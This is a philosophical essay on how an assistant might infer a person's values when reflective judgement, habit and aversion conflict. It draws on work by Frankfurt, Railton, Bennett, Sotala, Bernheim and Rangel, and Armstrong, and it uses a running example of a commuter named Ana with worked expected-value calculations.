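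Watson objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Ana wants the news and also wants not to want it, that doesn't explain why the second desire should override the first. She could have a third desire about the second, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson finds this arbitrary, and argues that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing before they ask anything about their desires. This seems right about ordinary decisions. When Ana plans her week, she thinks about novels and appointments, and her views about her own cravings follow from that. Frankfurt's question is still useful for addictions and compulsions, where the person's main problem is the desire itself.

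### What a better-informed person would want

A cool moment does not cure ignorance. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, asks whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe that it barely affects their health. He leaves the question open, but his way of representing values shows what the assistant would need to know to answer it. The total value of an outcome o is what it is worth for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about:

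V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x

Suppose smoking is worth 5 to someone for its own sake, and getting lung disease would be worth −40. If they believe that smoking raises their risk of the disease from 10 to 11 per cent, the added risk subtracts 0.4 and smoking is worth 4.6 overall. If it really raises the risk from 10 to 40 per cent, the added risk subtracts 12 and smoking is worth −7. Another smoker with the same false belief might enjoy smoking three times as much, so smoking would still be worth 15 − 12 = 3 to them after the belief is corrected. Both people smoke today, so the assistant can't tell which one would stop unless it knows why they smoke.

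Several philosophers define what is good for a person by a correction of this kind. David Lewis held, in his own *Dispositional theories of value* from the 1989 symposium, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing he meant desiring to desire it, which is close to Frankfurt's idea, and by ideal conditions he meant imagining the thing as fully and vividly as possible. An inference system would then have to estimate what Ana would want to want if she could picture a year of reading novels, or a year of missed appointments, in full detail.

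Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) adds a distinction between the adviser and the person advised. It defines a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. A fully informed Ana would know how every novel ends, and might not want to read any of them. But she could still want the actual Ana, who doesn't know the endings, to enjoy the novels. So the assistant would have to predict what the informed Ana would recommend to the actual Ana, not what she would choose for herself.

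In the formula, correcting beliefs leaves r(o) unchanged, but vivid imagination might change what people want for its own sake. Nobody can observe the result, so the further an inference system moves from what Ana has said, the more it relies on its theory of how she would change.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, decides to turn Jim in, and sets off to do it. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

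In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Huck's story to show that sympathy can be better than a person's principles. An assistant that gave Huck's considered judgement the final say would have helped him hand Jim over and treated his sympathy as an obstacle, like Ana's dread of the letters. The story is also a reason not to take Greene's distrust of automatic moral reactions too far.

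Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself during the journey, and that his feeling is a response to this, not just a lucky impulse. Because he can't state it as a reason, he acts for a good reason while believing that he has none. If she is right, his reluctance contains information that his explicit reasoning lacks, much as Cushman argues for habits and instincts.

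A defender of reflection can reply that Huck has hardly reflected. He applies a rule that the adults around him taught him and never asks whether it is justified. Watson considers a similar case, in which someone feels that divorce is wicked, and feels guilty at the thought of it, only because of their upbringing, but sees no reason to stay married. Watson denies that this attitude is one of the person's values, even though they express it in moral language. But unlike this person, Huck sincerely accepts the rule at the time. To say that he doesn't really value returning Jim, a defender has to rely on what Huck would think after more experience and better arguments.

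Huck probably would change his mind, partly because of his feelings for Jim. So the reply works only for a kind of reflection that treats feelings as evidence. Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who spoke of the strain that mass murder put on his men and praised them for overcoming it. Himmler had a terrible principle and put it above the feelings that might have corrected it. But a person with cruel feelings and decent principles would need the opposite correction, so feelings shouldn't always prevail either. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, without promising that sympathy is always right.

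What is right can also differ from what a person values. Readers side with Huck's sympathy partly because slavery was evil. The evil of slavery would justify an assistant in refusing to help return Jim, whatever Huck valued, but it doesn't prove that the sympathy expressed Huck's values better than the rule did. Arpaly's argument does support that claim, because she points to something lasting in how Huck sees Jim, which is much stronger evidence than a single impulse would be.

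### Does the ideal self speak for the actual one?

Huck's defenders appeal to a better-informed Huck. Connie Rosati questions this kind of appeal in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argues that to judge fairly between possible lives, the informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside, which takes more than facts. Someone who has spent years in a convent notices and cares about different things from someone who has spent them at sea, and one person may be unable to hold both points of view at once. Even if somebody could, the experience might change them so much that the actual person would have no reason to care what they thought.

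Railton separates the adviser from the person advised, which removes the simplest version of the problem, in which the ideal self just chooses what it would enjoy. But the adviser may no longer care about what makes the actual person who they are. Zhuang (2025) also argues, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, that the analysis has difficulty achieving all its goals. The argument focuses on what is good for a person for its own sake.

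In later work Rosati suggested a partial remedy: what an idealised self wants counts only if the actual person, thinking normally, would care about what they would want under those conditions. Ana might readily accept the opinion of an Ana who knew what the clinic's letters contained, but be indifferent to that of an Ana who had lived a thousand lives. This keeps the idealisation small enough for her to recognise herself in the result. The assistant can carry out some of the idealisation by telling her that only one letter in ten asks her to do anything and then asking her again. The answer comes from the actual Ana, who can object if the assistant has misunderstood her.

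Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise the common practice in behavioural economics of working out what people would choose if they made no mistakes and calling the result their true preferences. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. There is no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. The formal two-system models, with their separate deliberative reward, are open to the same criticism.

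Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. An economist might say that the display distorts his real preference. Infante and colleagues ask what someone with the same feelings but unlimited powers of reasoning would do. This reasoner might also feel a stronger desire for whatever he sees first, and choose it without any error of logic or fact. Removing mistakes would then leave a preference that still depends on the display. To get a single answer, the economist has to add a rule that displays shouldn't matter, and that rule doesn't come from the man's reasoning.

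This is a strong objection to the claim that Ana already has a complete, consistent set of values. It is a weaker objection to asking her what she thinks of how displays affect her choices. She may dislike their effect, or may not mind choosing whatever looks nice that day. Her answer is a judgement she makes now, and it need not have existed before the question. But if people partly form their values when asked about them, the assistant's choice of questions helps shape those values. An assistant that asked Ana every evening whether she had wasted her journey would probably hear different values from one that asked what she had enjoyed.

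### Reflection and the wish for approval

Reflection might also be partial because of where reflective desires come from. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, traces most of them to what he calls Approval Reward. He thinks the brain's inborn reward system makes people feel good when someone they admire seems pleased with them, and that imagining such a person's reaction produces some of the same reward. The desires people endorse would then be roughly those that would impress their friends and idols. Other parts of the reward system mostly produce what people call urges, such as the urge to eat when hungry.

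The theory would explain why people so often want candy without wanting to want it, and dislike homework while wishing they liked it. It would also explain long-term planning. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels proud straight away, even though they seem to be accepting an unpleasant present for a later reward. Similarly, when Ana tells her friend that she intends to read novels, she may enjoy being a person with that intention.

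If this is right, giving reflection the final say gives the people Ana admires a lot of influence. If her friends looked down on fiction and admired people who kept up with politics, she might describe the novels as an escape and the news as her real interest, and the assistant would then infer her friends' tastes.

Byrnes doesn't present the theory as a reason to reject reflective desires, and it is not a good reason to reject all of them. On his account, hunger and compassion also come from inborn rewards, so that origin can't discredit one desire without discrediting the others. He also thinks that Approval Reward underlies much of people's kindness and their pride in acting well. The theory is still speculative, since it relies on what he describes as hypothesised groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain.

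Smith's part of the symposium distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it, which helps to separate borrowed standards from a person's own. Someone may know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter and not care about following the rule. Ana may likewise know that her friends think well of readers. To find out whether she also embraces that standard, the assistant could look at what she does when nobody would know, or at whether she keeps her aim when she is in different company. She reads alone at home on most Sundays, which suggests that her interest in novels is more than a wish to impress. If she had dropped them as soon as a new group of friends started laughing at fiction, her Sunday remarks would deserve less weight.

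### Values as feelings attached to ideas

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers an alternative to endorsement as the starting point. It suggests that human values are concepts that carry positive or negative feeling (affect). The brain groups situations that have led to reward into a concept and attaches a good feeling to it. People can then come to value what the concept stands for even after the original reward has gone. A child whose parents praised honesty may grow into an adult who cares about honesty when nobody is there to praise it.

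An inference system built on this idea would first look for a person's sources of reward, including food, pain, emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps needs such as independence. It would then map which feelings the person attaches to which concepts, and use the map to rank possible futures. Feelings can spread from one concept to another, so the map would also have to track how they spread. Sotala describes how someone who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, then situations where somebody might invite them to one. Ana's dread may have spread in the same way from one bad result to the clinic's name.

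Sotala gives liking priority over wanting, because things that people want without liking seem closer to compulsions. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. He looks beyond choices partly because of an experiment in which children could point at a tray with five treats or one with two, knowing that they would get the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five and so got the one with two. Someone who inferred their preferences from these choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

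The definition explains well why love and friendship belong among a person's values, and it would give weight to Huck's affection for Jim. It does worse when people disown a feeling. Someone may feel uneasy around members of another race, think the reaction shameful and work to get rid of it. The unease is negative affect attached to a concept, so the definition seems to count it as a value. Sotala can reply that the idea of being prejudiced also carries negative affect, which competes with the unease, just as he would represent an addict's wish to quit by bad feelings about being a drug user. But the person doesn't regard the two feelings as the same kind of thing, and would still reject the unease when it was stronger. Sotala acknowledges that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

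To settle conflicts, Sotala borrows Jonathan Haidt's description of moral reasoning, in which people look at a problem from different sides until one answer feels right. An inference system could simulate this process with more intuitions than a person can keep in mind. The result may depend on the order in which a person considers the questions. If each decision weakens the intuitions that lost, someone who first considers whether to tell a friend a painful truth may reach a different view about privacy from someone who first considers whether to read a diary. Sotala sees this as an opportunity, because the system might steer people towards whichever acceptable set of values is easiest to satisfy. Such steering could be bad for the person, so he requires the person's present values to approve of it. Even an account that starts from feelings therefore relies on endorsement to decide which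 changes to accept.

### What happens when people explain their preferences

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether thinking about the reasons for a preference improves it. They asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, whose rankings by experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* ranged from 1st to 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others answered questions on an unrelated subject. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

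Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people mention reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their preference to fit those reasons. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for wanting to take various courses were less likely to sign up for the ones earlier students had rated highly.

An expert's opinion is a poor standard for what someone else should enjoy, so a 1993 follow-up by Wilson and colleagues is more relevant to values. Students chose a poster to take home. About a third of those who had first explained their preferences picked a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, while hardly anyone in the comparison group did. Three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the comparison group.

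Later studies found the same effect in other tasks, but also found limits to it. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked basketball fans to predict the results of real games, and those who analysed their reasons did worse. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like a set of advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. A stronger claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought, did not hold up when Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested it with 399 people. The evidence therefore supports being cautious about explaining one's tastes, but it doesn't support giving up on deliberation.

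Participants in these experiments spent only a few minutes explaining their preferences about jams and posters, and nobody knows how far the results extend to larger decisions. The results suggest that Ana's assistant would take a risk by asking, "Why do you like the news app?" She may reply that it keeps her informed, because that is easy to say, and then come to believe it. Asking whether she enjoyed this morning's journey avoids the problem. Asking whether she wants to look after her health is different again, because she can state an aim without explaining a taste.

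Asking other people which part of Ana is the real one would be no safer. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to see someone's "true self" in whatever they themselves consider good. One experiment described a man who either believed homosexuality was wrong but felt attracted to men, or believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see the accepting side as his true self, whether that side was the feeling or the belief.

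The participants used their own values to decide which side was the real person, rather than a rule that always favoured reflection or feeling. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) later found the belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. These findings weaken any argument that relies on a strong sense of which side is authentic, including the sense that Huck's sympathy was the real Huck. They also mean that a program trained on people's judgements about true selves would learn the judges' morality and report it as Ana's values.

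### When reflection earns weight

Reflective judgement has a good claim to authority over what a person is aiming at. Habits and flinches can't compare two aims and judge which is worth more, and a person needs that same capacity to disagree with an assistant's answer. The claim is strongest when the person has the relevant facts, gives the same answer in different moods and different company, and has taken their feelings into account. It is much weaker when they are predicting what they will enjoy, explaining a taste, or repeating a rule they have never questioned. If someone has a strong and lasting feeling against a considered plan, as Huck did, that is a reason to reconsider the plan before acting, especially if it would hurt someone.

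Ana's wish to look after her health does well by these standards. She would probably say the same thing to a doctor, a friend or a stranger, and her dread of the letters suggests that being ill matters to her. The assistant can give this wish a good deal of authority over the dread. Her wish to read novels on the train is less secure, because it partly depends on predicting what she will enjoy in a noisy carriage. A few weeks of journeys are better evidence about that than anything she can work out at home.

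The mornings when she is exhausted need a different approach. On the train, tiredness may be affecting her judgement, and Watson notes that a desire can make its object seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts. But on Sunday she may not have thought about being exhausted. The following weekend, when she is rested, the assistant can describe last Tuesday to her and ask whether she would have wanted the extra twenty minutes. If she says yes, it can let her have them the next time she sleeps badly.

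## Can an inference system avoid naming one winner?

When the assistant asks a rested Ana about her exhausted mornings, it still uses her reflection to settle the conflict. A designer may not want any one learning system to prevail in every conflict. The assistant could instead act only where Ana's choices agree, follow whichever system has been more reliable, combine her conflicting preferences under written rules, or remain uncertain about which system's values count and prefer actions that are easy to undo.

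### Acting only where choices agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion economists can use to judge people's welfare from their choices without first deciding what each person really wants. An option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The criterion counts moving the person from y to x as an improvement only in that case, and it leaves all other comparisons open.

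"Never" covers every condition in which the person might choose, such as the time of the decision, the default option or an arbitrary number they have just seen. Bernheim and Rangel separate these conditions from the options by imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a friend picks a red car for Ana, the car is still red, so its colour is part of the option. But it is no longer "chosen by Ana on Monday morning", so the time of choosing is a condition.

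Suppose Ana can spend her journey on the news app, a novel or a word game. She picks the novel when she decides on Sunday and the app when she decides on the train, and she never picks the game when either of the others is available. The criterion ranks both the app and the novel above the game, but it doesn't rank the app against the novel. Bernheim and Rangel describe both sides of this kind of conflict, which choices alone can't settle. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away, and others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

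*Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) measures how often the criterion gives no answer. In one experiment, 102 students chose between plans that each paid €48 in instalments, facing every possible menu within two sets of four plans. About half of them chose inconsistently. For those students, the criterion could compare 80 per cent of the pairs on average, but for 9 per cent of them it could compare half the pairs or fewer. The other dataset covered ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people who lived alone. All of them chose inconsistently at some point, yet the criterion could compare 99.2 per cent of the pairs of baskets each person had bought. For 19 per cent of the shoppers its rankings were circular, which can happen when the data don't include a choice from every possible menu.

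These are good results, but Ana's case is harder. Every payment in the experiment was at least three months away, so the students had no immediate temptation to resist. Each pair of plans also appeared together on only four menus, so there were few chances to slip. Someone who slips on average once in 100 choices has a 95 per cent chance of slipping at least once in 300, and a single slip leaves a pair undecided. A noisily rational person picks every option sometimes, so with enough data the criterion would leave every pair undecided.

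The criterion also gives little guidance on long-term plans. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to a standard model of temptation, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after today by a factor such as 0.95. Ignoring any other discounting, this person would give up 1 unit today for anything above 1.05 units in a month. The criterion supports the sacrifice only if the later reward is above 4.7 units, because it also covers ways of deciding in which the person faces the temptation again every day. For a reward a year away, the threshold is more than 100 million units.

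Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst narrow the criterion by leaving out choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that these visitors don't mind being hit. If Ana avoids the clinic's emails because she wrongly believes that they all contain bad news, her assistant could leave out that avoidance for the same reason. That reason doesn't apply to her choices on the train, where she knows what is in the app. A designer who left those out because habit produced them would be picking reflection as the winner.

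### Trusting the more reliable system

The brain also has to divide control between its systems, and an assistant could copy its method. Daw and colleagues proposed that the system with the more certain estimate takes over. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) tested a version that needs less computation, and *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes and extends it. In this version, the brain tracks each system's recent errors and gives more control to the system with the better record. An error is a gap between expected and actual reward for the habitual system, and a surprise about where an action led for the deliberative system.

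Brain scans supported the idea, since activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both systems. O'Doherty and colleagues report that this activity was linked to regions that store habit values but not to those that store deliberative ones. They suggest that habit may control behaviour by default and that the brain suppresses it when planning seems worthwhile. They say researchers know much less about how the brain arbitrates between Pavlovian responses and the other systems, so this method helps little with Ana's dread of the letters.

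In the 2019 experiment, 24 adults made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens. The researchers varied how predictably the first choice led to the next stage and how many options people had at that stage. People planned more when there were more options, but fell back on cached values when the task was both complex and unpredictable. So a learning system can lose control of behaviour because it has become too difficult to use, even if its aims are good.

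At the start of each trial, the screen showed how many cents each token was worth, so the reward was known and reliability could only mean skill at getting it. Nobody has fixed the reward for Ana on the train. Suppose her habit predicts 3 units of relief from opening the app and she gets 3.1. If the reward is relief, the error is 0.1. If the reward is learning, and she gets only 1 unit of it, the same prediction has an error of 2. The designer therefore has to choose the reward before measuring reliability. The deliberative system's record doesn't help with that choice, because it concerns only where actions lead, and the man who plotted to get a former colleague sacked could have had a perfect record.

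An assistant could avoid choosing the reward itself by letting the person judge the results. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, found that people already use the results of their decisions to learn which kind of moral thinking to trust. Across four experiments, they gave 2,328 people a series of 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each, a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw what happened after each decision. For one group, following the rule always turned out well and weighing costs and benefits always turned out badly, while for the other group it was the reverse.

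In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52 to 68 per cent when that option worked, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent when the rule worked. The effect also carried over to new decisions. In the second experiment, people divided £200 between a charity that supports infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional research. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity about £98 on average, compared with £87 in the other group. In the fourth experiment, people who had learned about strategies in general still showed the effect about two hours later, in what they took to be an unrelated study.

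Maier and colleagues propose a model in which people compare how right a decision seems afterwards with what they expected, then rely more or less on the strategy that produced it. Because people in this model learn from their own moral evaluations, it suits Ana's assistant better than a task with tokens does. After each journey, the assistant could ask Ana how good the half-hour had been and give more weight to whichever system had chosen well by her standards.

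But this assumes that her later evaluation is the right standard. Maier and colleagues say that relying on participants' own evaluations "sidesteps" the question of how people decide what counts as a good outcome. Learning from outcomes would also give too little weight to the kind of aversion that should be treated as a constraint. Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever happens has no reason to abandon the rule after 13 bad outcomes.

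Cost-benefit reasoning may have another advantage under this kind of learning. In the last three experiments, 86 to 93 per cent of people seemed to learn about strategies in general when cost-benefit reasoning worked, but only 28 to 42 per cent did when rules worked. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy that gets credit for every success, whereas credit for following rules is spread over many rules.

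The results people see also affect what they learn. The researchers decided which strategy would succeed, and people's moral convictions shifted accordingly. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lieder, adds that learning depends on which consequences people attend to, including effects on distant others. An assistant that reminded Ana of every dull journey with the app, but not the dull ones with a novel, would teach her to distrust her habit.

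### Combining preferences under written rules

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour can't reveal a person's reward function, later proposed a way to build one from the person's many smaller preferences. He calls this synthesising a utility function, because he doesn't think a finished one already exists.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure. The program starts with partial preferences, which are simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", each paired with the picture of the world the person had in mind when making it. It sorts these comparisons by level. "The news is better than a novel when I'm bored" is about the world, while "I don't want boredom to decide what I read" is about another preference, which makes it a meta-preference. The program then works from the highest level down, updating its own procedure after each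 level, until it has a single ranking of possible histories of the world.

Suppose Ana's preference for the news has a weight of 3 and her preference for novels has a weight of 2. If the program first applies her meta-preference about boredom, which halves the weight of the news, novels win by 2 to 1.5. If it instead counts the meta-preference as another vote for novels, with a weight of 0.5, the news wins by 3 to 2.5. Only the rule for combining her preferences differs between the two cases.

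Bernheim and Rangel had already objected to giving the higher level priority. They discuss "meta-choices", in which a person chooses which of their own choices should count. A meta-choice is also made in some particular condition. If Ana decides on Sunday that her Sunday choices should overrule her choices on the train, she is away from the train when she makes that decision too, so it can't be neutral between the two. An economist could look for a further choice about which meta-choices to trust, but that choice would need the same justification, and so on without end. Different levels might also contradict each other.

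Armstrong's procedure doesn't have to favour careful reasoning, however. In *Toy model #6*, he treats rationality as just one way of resolving conflicts between preferences, and the person's meta-preferences determine how far to use it. He points out that people don't always change their views just because they can't find the flaw in an argument, and that this can be sensible if they don't reason well. Huckleberry Finn could have had a meta-preference for staying loyal to a friend even when he couldn't answer the case against it, and the procedure would then have protected his sympathy for Jim from his bad principles.

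However, someone has to write the rules before the program can apply them. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the program would do most of the inference, but people would have to build in the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. These are normative assumptions, as Armstrong's own theorem would suggest. Writing them down has an advantage over leaving them implicit in a standard method, because Ana could read the rule that halved the weight of the news and object to it.

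Some critics reject the goal itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic and against assuming that a utility function can represent what people are trying to satisfy. If Ana's wish to be a good friend isn't a quantity to trade against her wish for news, the program misrepresents her by giving both wishes weights, however it then combines them.

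### Staying unsure whose values count

The assistant could also remain uncertain about which system to follow and choose the action that does best on average across the possibilities. Suppose it has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.5 that Ana's reflective judgement is the right guide to her values, 0.3 that her habit is and 0.2 that her aversion is. It can block the news app on the train, do nothing, or show a reminder about novels that Ana can remove with one tap. The table gives each action an invented score by each system's standards.

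| Action | Reflection (0.5) | Habit (0.3) | Aversion (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the app | 8 | −10 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | −4 | 4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Removable reminder | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1.7 |

Blocking gets −2 from aversion because Ana, with no news to read, might turn to her inbox, where the clinic's emails are. Its expected score is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.6. The reminder wins although no system ranks it first. Under reflection it has half the benefit of blocking, and it does little harm if reflection turns out to be the wrong system to follow.

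The reminder also lets the assistant learn more before it does anything drastic. If Ana reads a few novels on the train and dislikes them all, the assistant can drop the idea. Blocking the app would hide how often she still wanted it, and doing nothing would show only the behaviour the assistant has already seen.

This kind of caution suits the news better than the clinic's letters, because doing nothing is also an action, and it isn't always the reversible one. In the earlier example, opening a letter gained Ana 4 units on average, even after subtracting the dread. An assistant that left five letters unread while it decided would lose her 20 units on average, and the harm from a missed scan might be irreversible.

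### The systems share no scale

The reminder's win depends on how the assistant compares scores from different systems, which it cannot learn from Ana's behaviour. Reflection ranks blocking above the reminder and the reminder above doing nothing. Multiplying all its scores by 3 preserves that order and the relative sizes of the gaps. But it raises the expected score of blocking to 0.5 × 24 − 3 − 0.4 = 8.6 and the reminder's to only 5.7, so the assistant should now block the app.

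Tripling reflection's scores changes the ranking in the same way as raising the credence in reflection from 50 to 75 per cent and shrinking the other two in proportion. An arbitrary choice of units can therefore override the 50 per cent, even if the designer chose it carefully. To settle how much each system should count, the designer also has to decide how to scale its scores.

Peysakhovich's model of cravings and self-control has the same gap. Money doesn't provide a common scale either. Ana might pay £5 on Sunday to have the app blocked and £5 on the train to have it back, and someone would have to decide which payment should count. Maier and colleagues didn't face this problem, because they modelled each participant's learning with that person's own evaluations and never had to weigh one person's standard against another's.

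One common proposal is to rescale each system's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. The reminder then wins with 0.15, and the other two actions tie at −0.08. But the result depends on which options are on the list, including ones the assistant would never choose. Suppose the designer adds a fourth option, locking Ana's whole phone for the day, which scores 0 for reflection, −100 for habit and −20 for aversion, because she couldn't call for help. This option comes last, but its extreme scores shrink the differences between the other options for habit and aversion, and blocking the app now beats the reminder by 0.28 to 0.16.

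A weighted vote needs no scale, because it uses only each system's ranking of the actions. The reminder beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.3, with aversion ranking the two equally, and ties with blocking at 0.5 each. But a vote doesn't account for how much is at stake, so a mild preference counts as much as an attempt to avoid a disaster.

The designer can at least check how much a decision depends on the scale. If the scores for habit and aversion stay at their original values, the reminder is the best option as long as the multiplier on reflection's scores is between about 0.4 and 1.55. Someone who finds that range plausible can use the reminder without choosing an exact number. Someone who thinks reflection's concerns are three times as serious will disagree and should explain why.

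### Asking Ana

If the assistant could find out for certain which system to follow, it would block the app if the answer was reflection, do nothing if it was habit, and either do nothing or use the reminder if it was aversion. Its expected score would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.2, compared with 1.7 for the reminder alone. Knowing the answer would therefore be worth 3.5, which seems a good reason to ask Ana.

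Her answer would come mostly from deliberation, though. Suppose the assistant asks on Sunday whether it should block the app, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she says yes. If her deliberation would give that answer whether or not reflection was the right guide to her values, a yes shouldn't change the assistant's credences at all. A careless designer might assume that she would say yes only 20 per cent of the time if habit or aversion were the right guide. The assistant's credence in reflection would then jump from 0.5 to

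(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

With that credence and the original scores, blocking scores 5.3 and the reminder scores 3.2. The assistant would have taken an answer from one of the competing learning systems and treated it as an impartial decision between them.

Other ways of inferring Ana's values favour other learning systems. If the assistant counts how often she dismisses the reminder on the train, it may be measuring habit, and if it tracks whether she opens a message about the clinic, it may be measuring dread. The wording of a question can also change the answer. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports experiments in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, while people who thought about their intuitions showed no similar increase. The effect on their attention to costs and benefits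 varied between experiments. An assistant that asks Ana for reasons may therefore hear more about what she thinks she ought to do than one that asks how she feels.

Asking Ana is still useful for questions that her deliberation can answer well. She can tell the assistant that she needs the news before a meeting, that she missed a clinic appointment last year, or that she finds the reminder irritating. These facts can change the scores in the table, but they don't settle which learning system's scores should count. The assistant can also ask the same short question at different times, such as on Sunday, on the train and on the platform just after she gets off. If she wants the block on all three occasions, the assistant no longer has to choose between her answers. If she wants it only on Sunday, her answers really do conflict, and the assistant shouldn't hide that by averaging them.

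Her answer can also matter as permission. It is her phone, and many people would think that the assistant shouldn't block anything on it without her agreement, however high the expected score. That is a normative assumption too, and it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if Ana agrees to the block on Sunday and withdraws her agreement on the train. The designer must decide in advance which decision the assistant will obey, and the assistant should tell Ana before she agrees.
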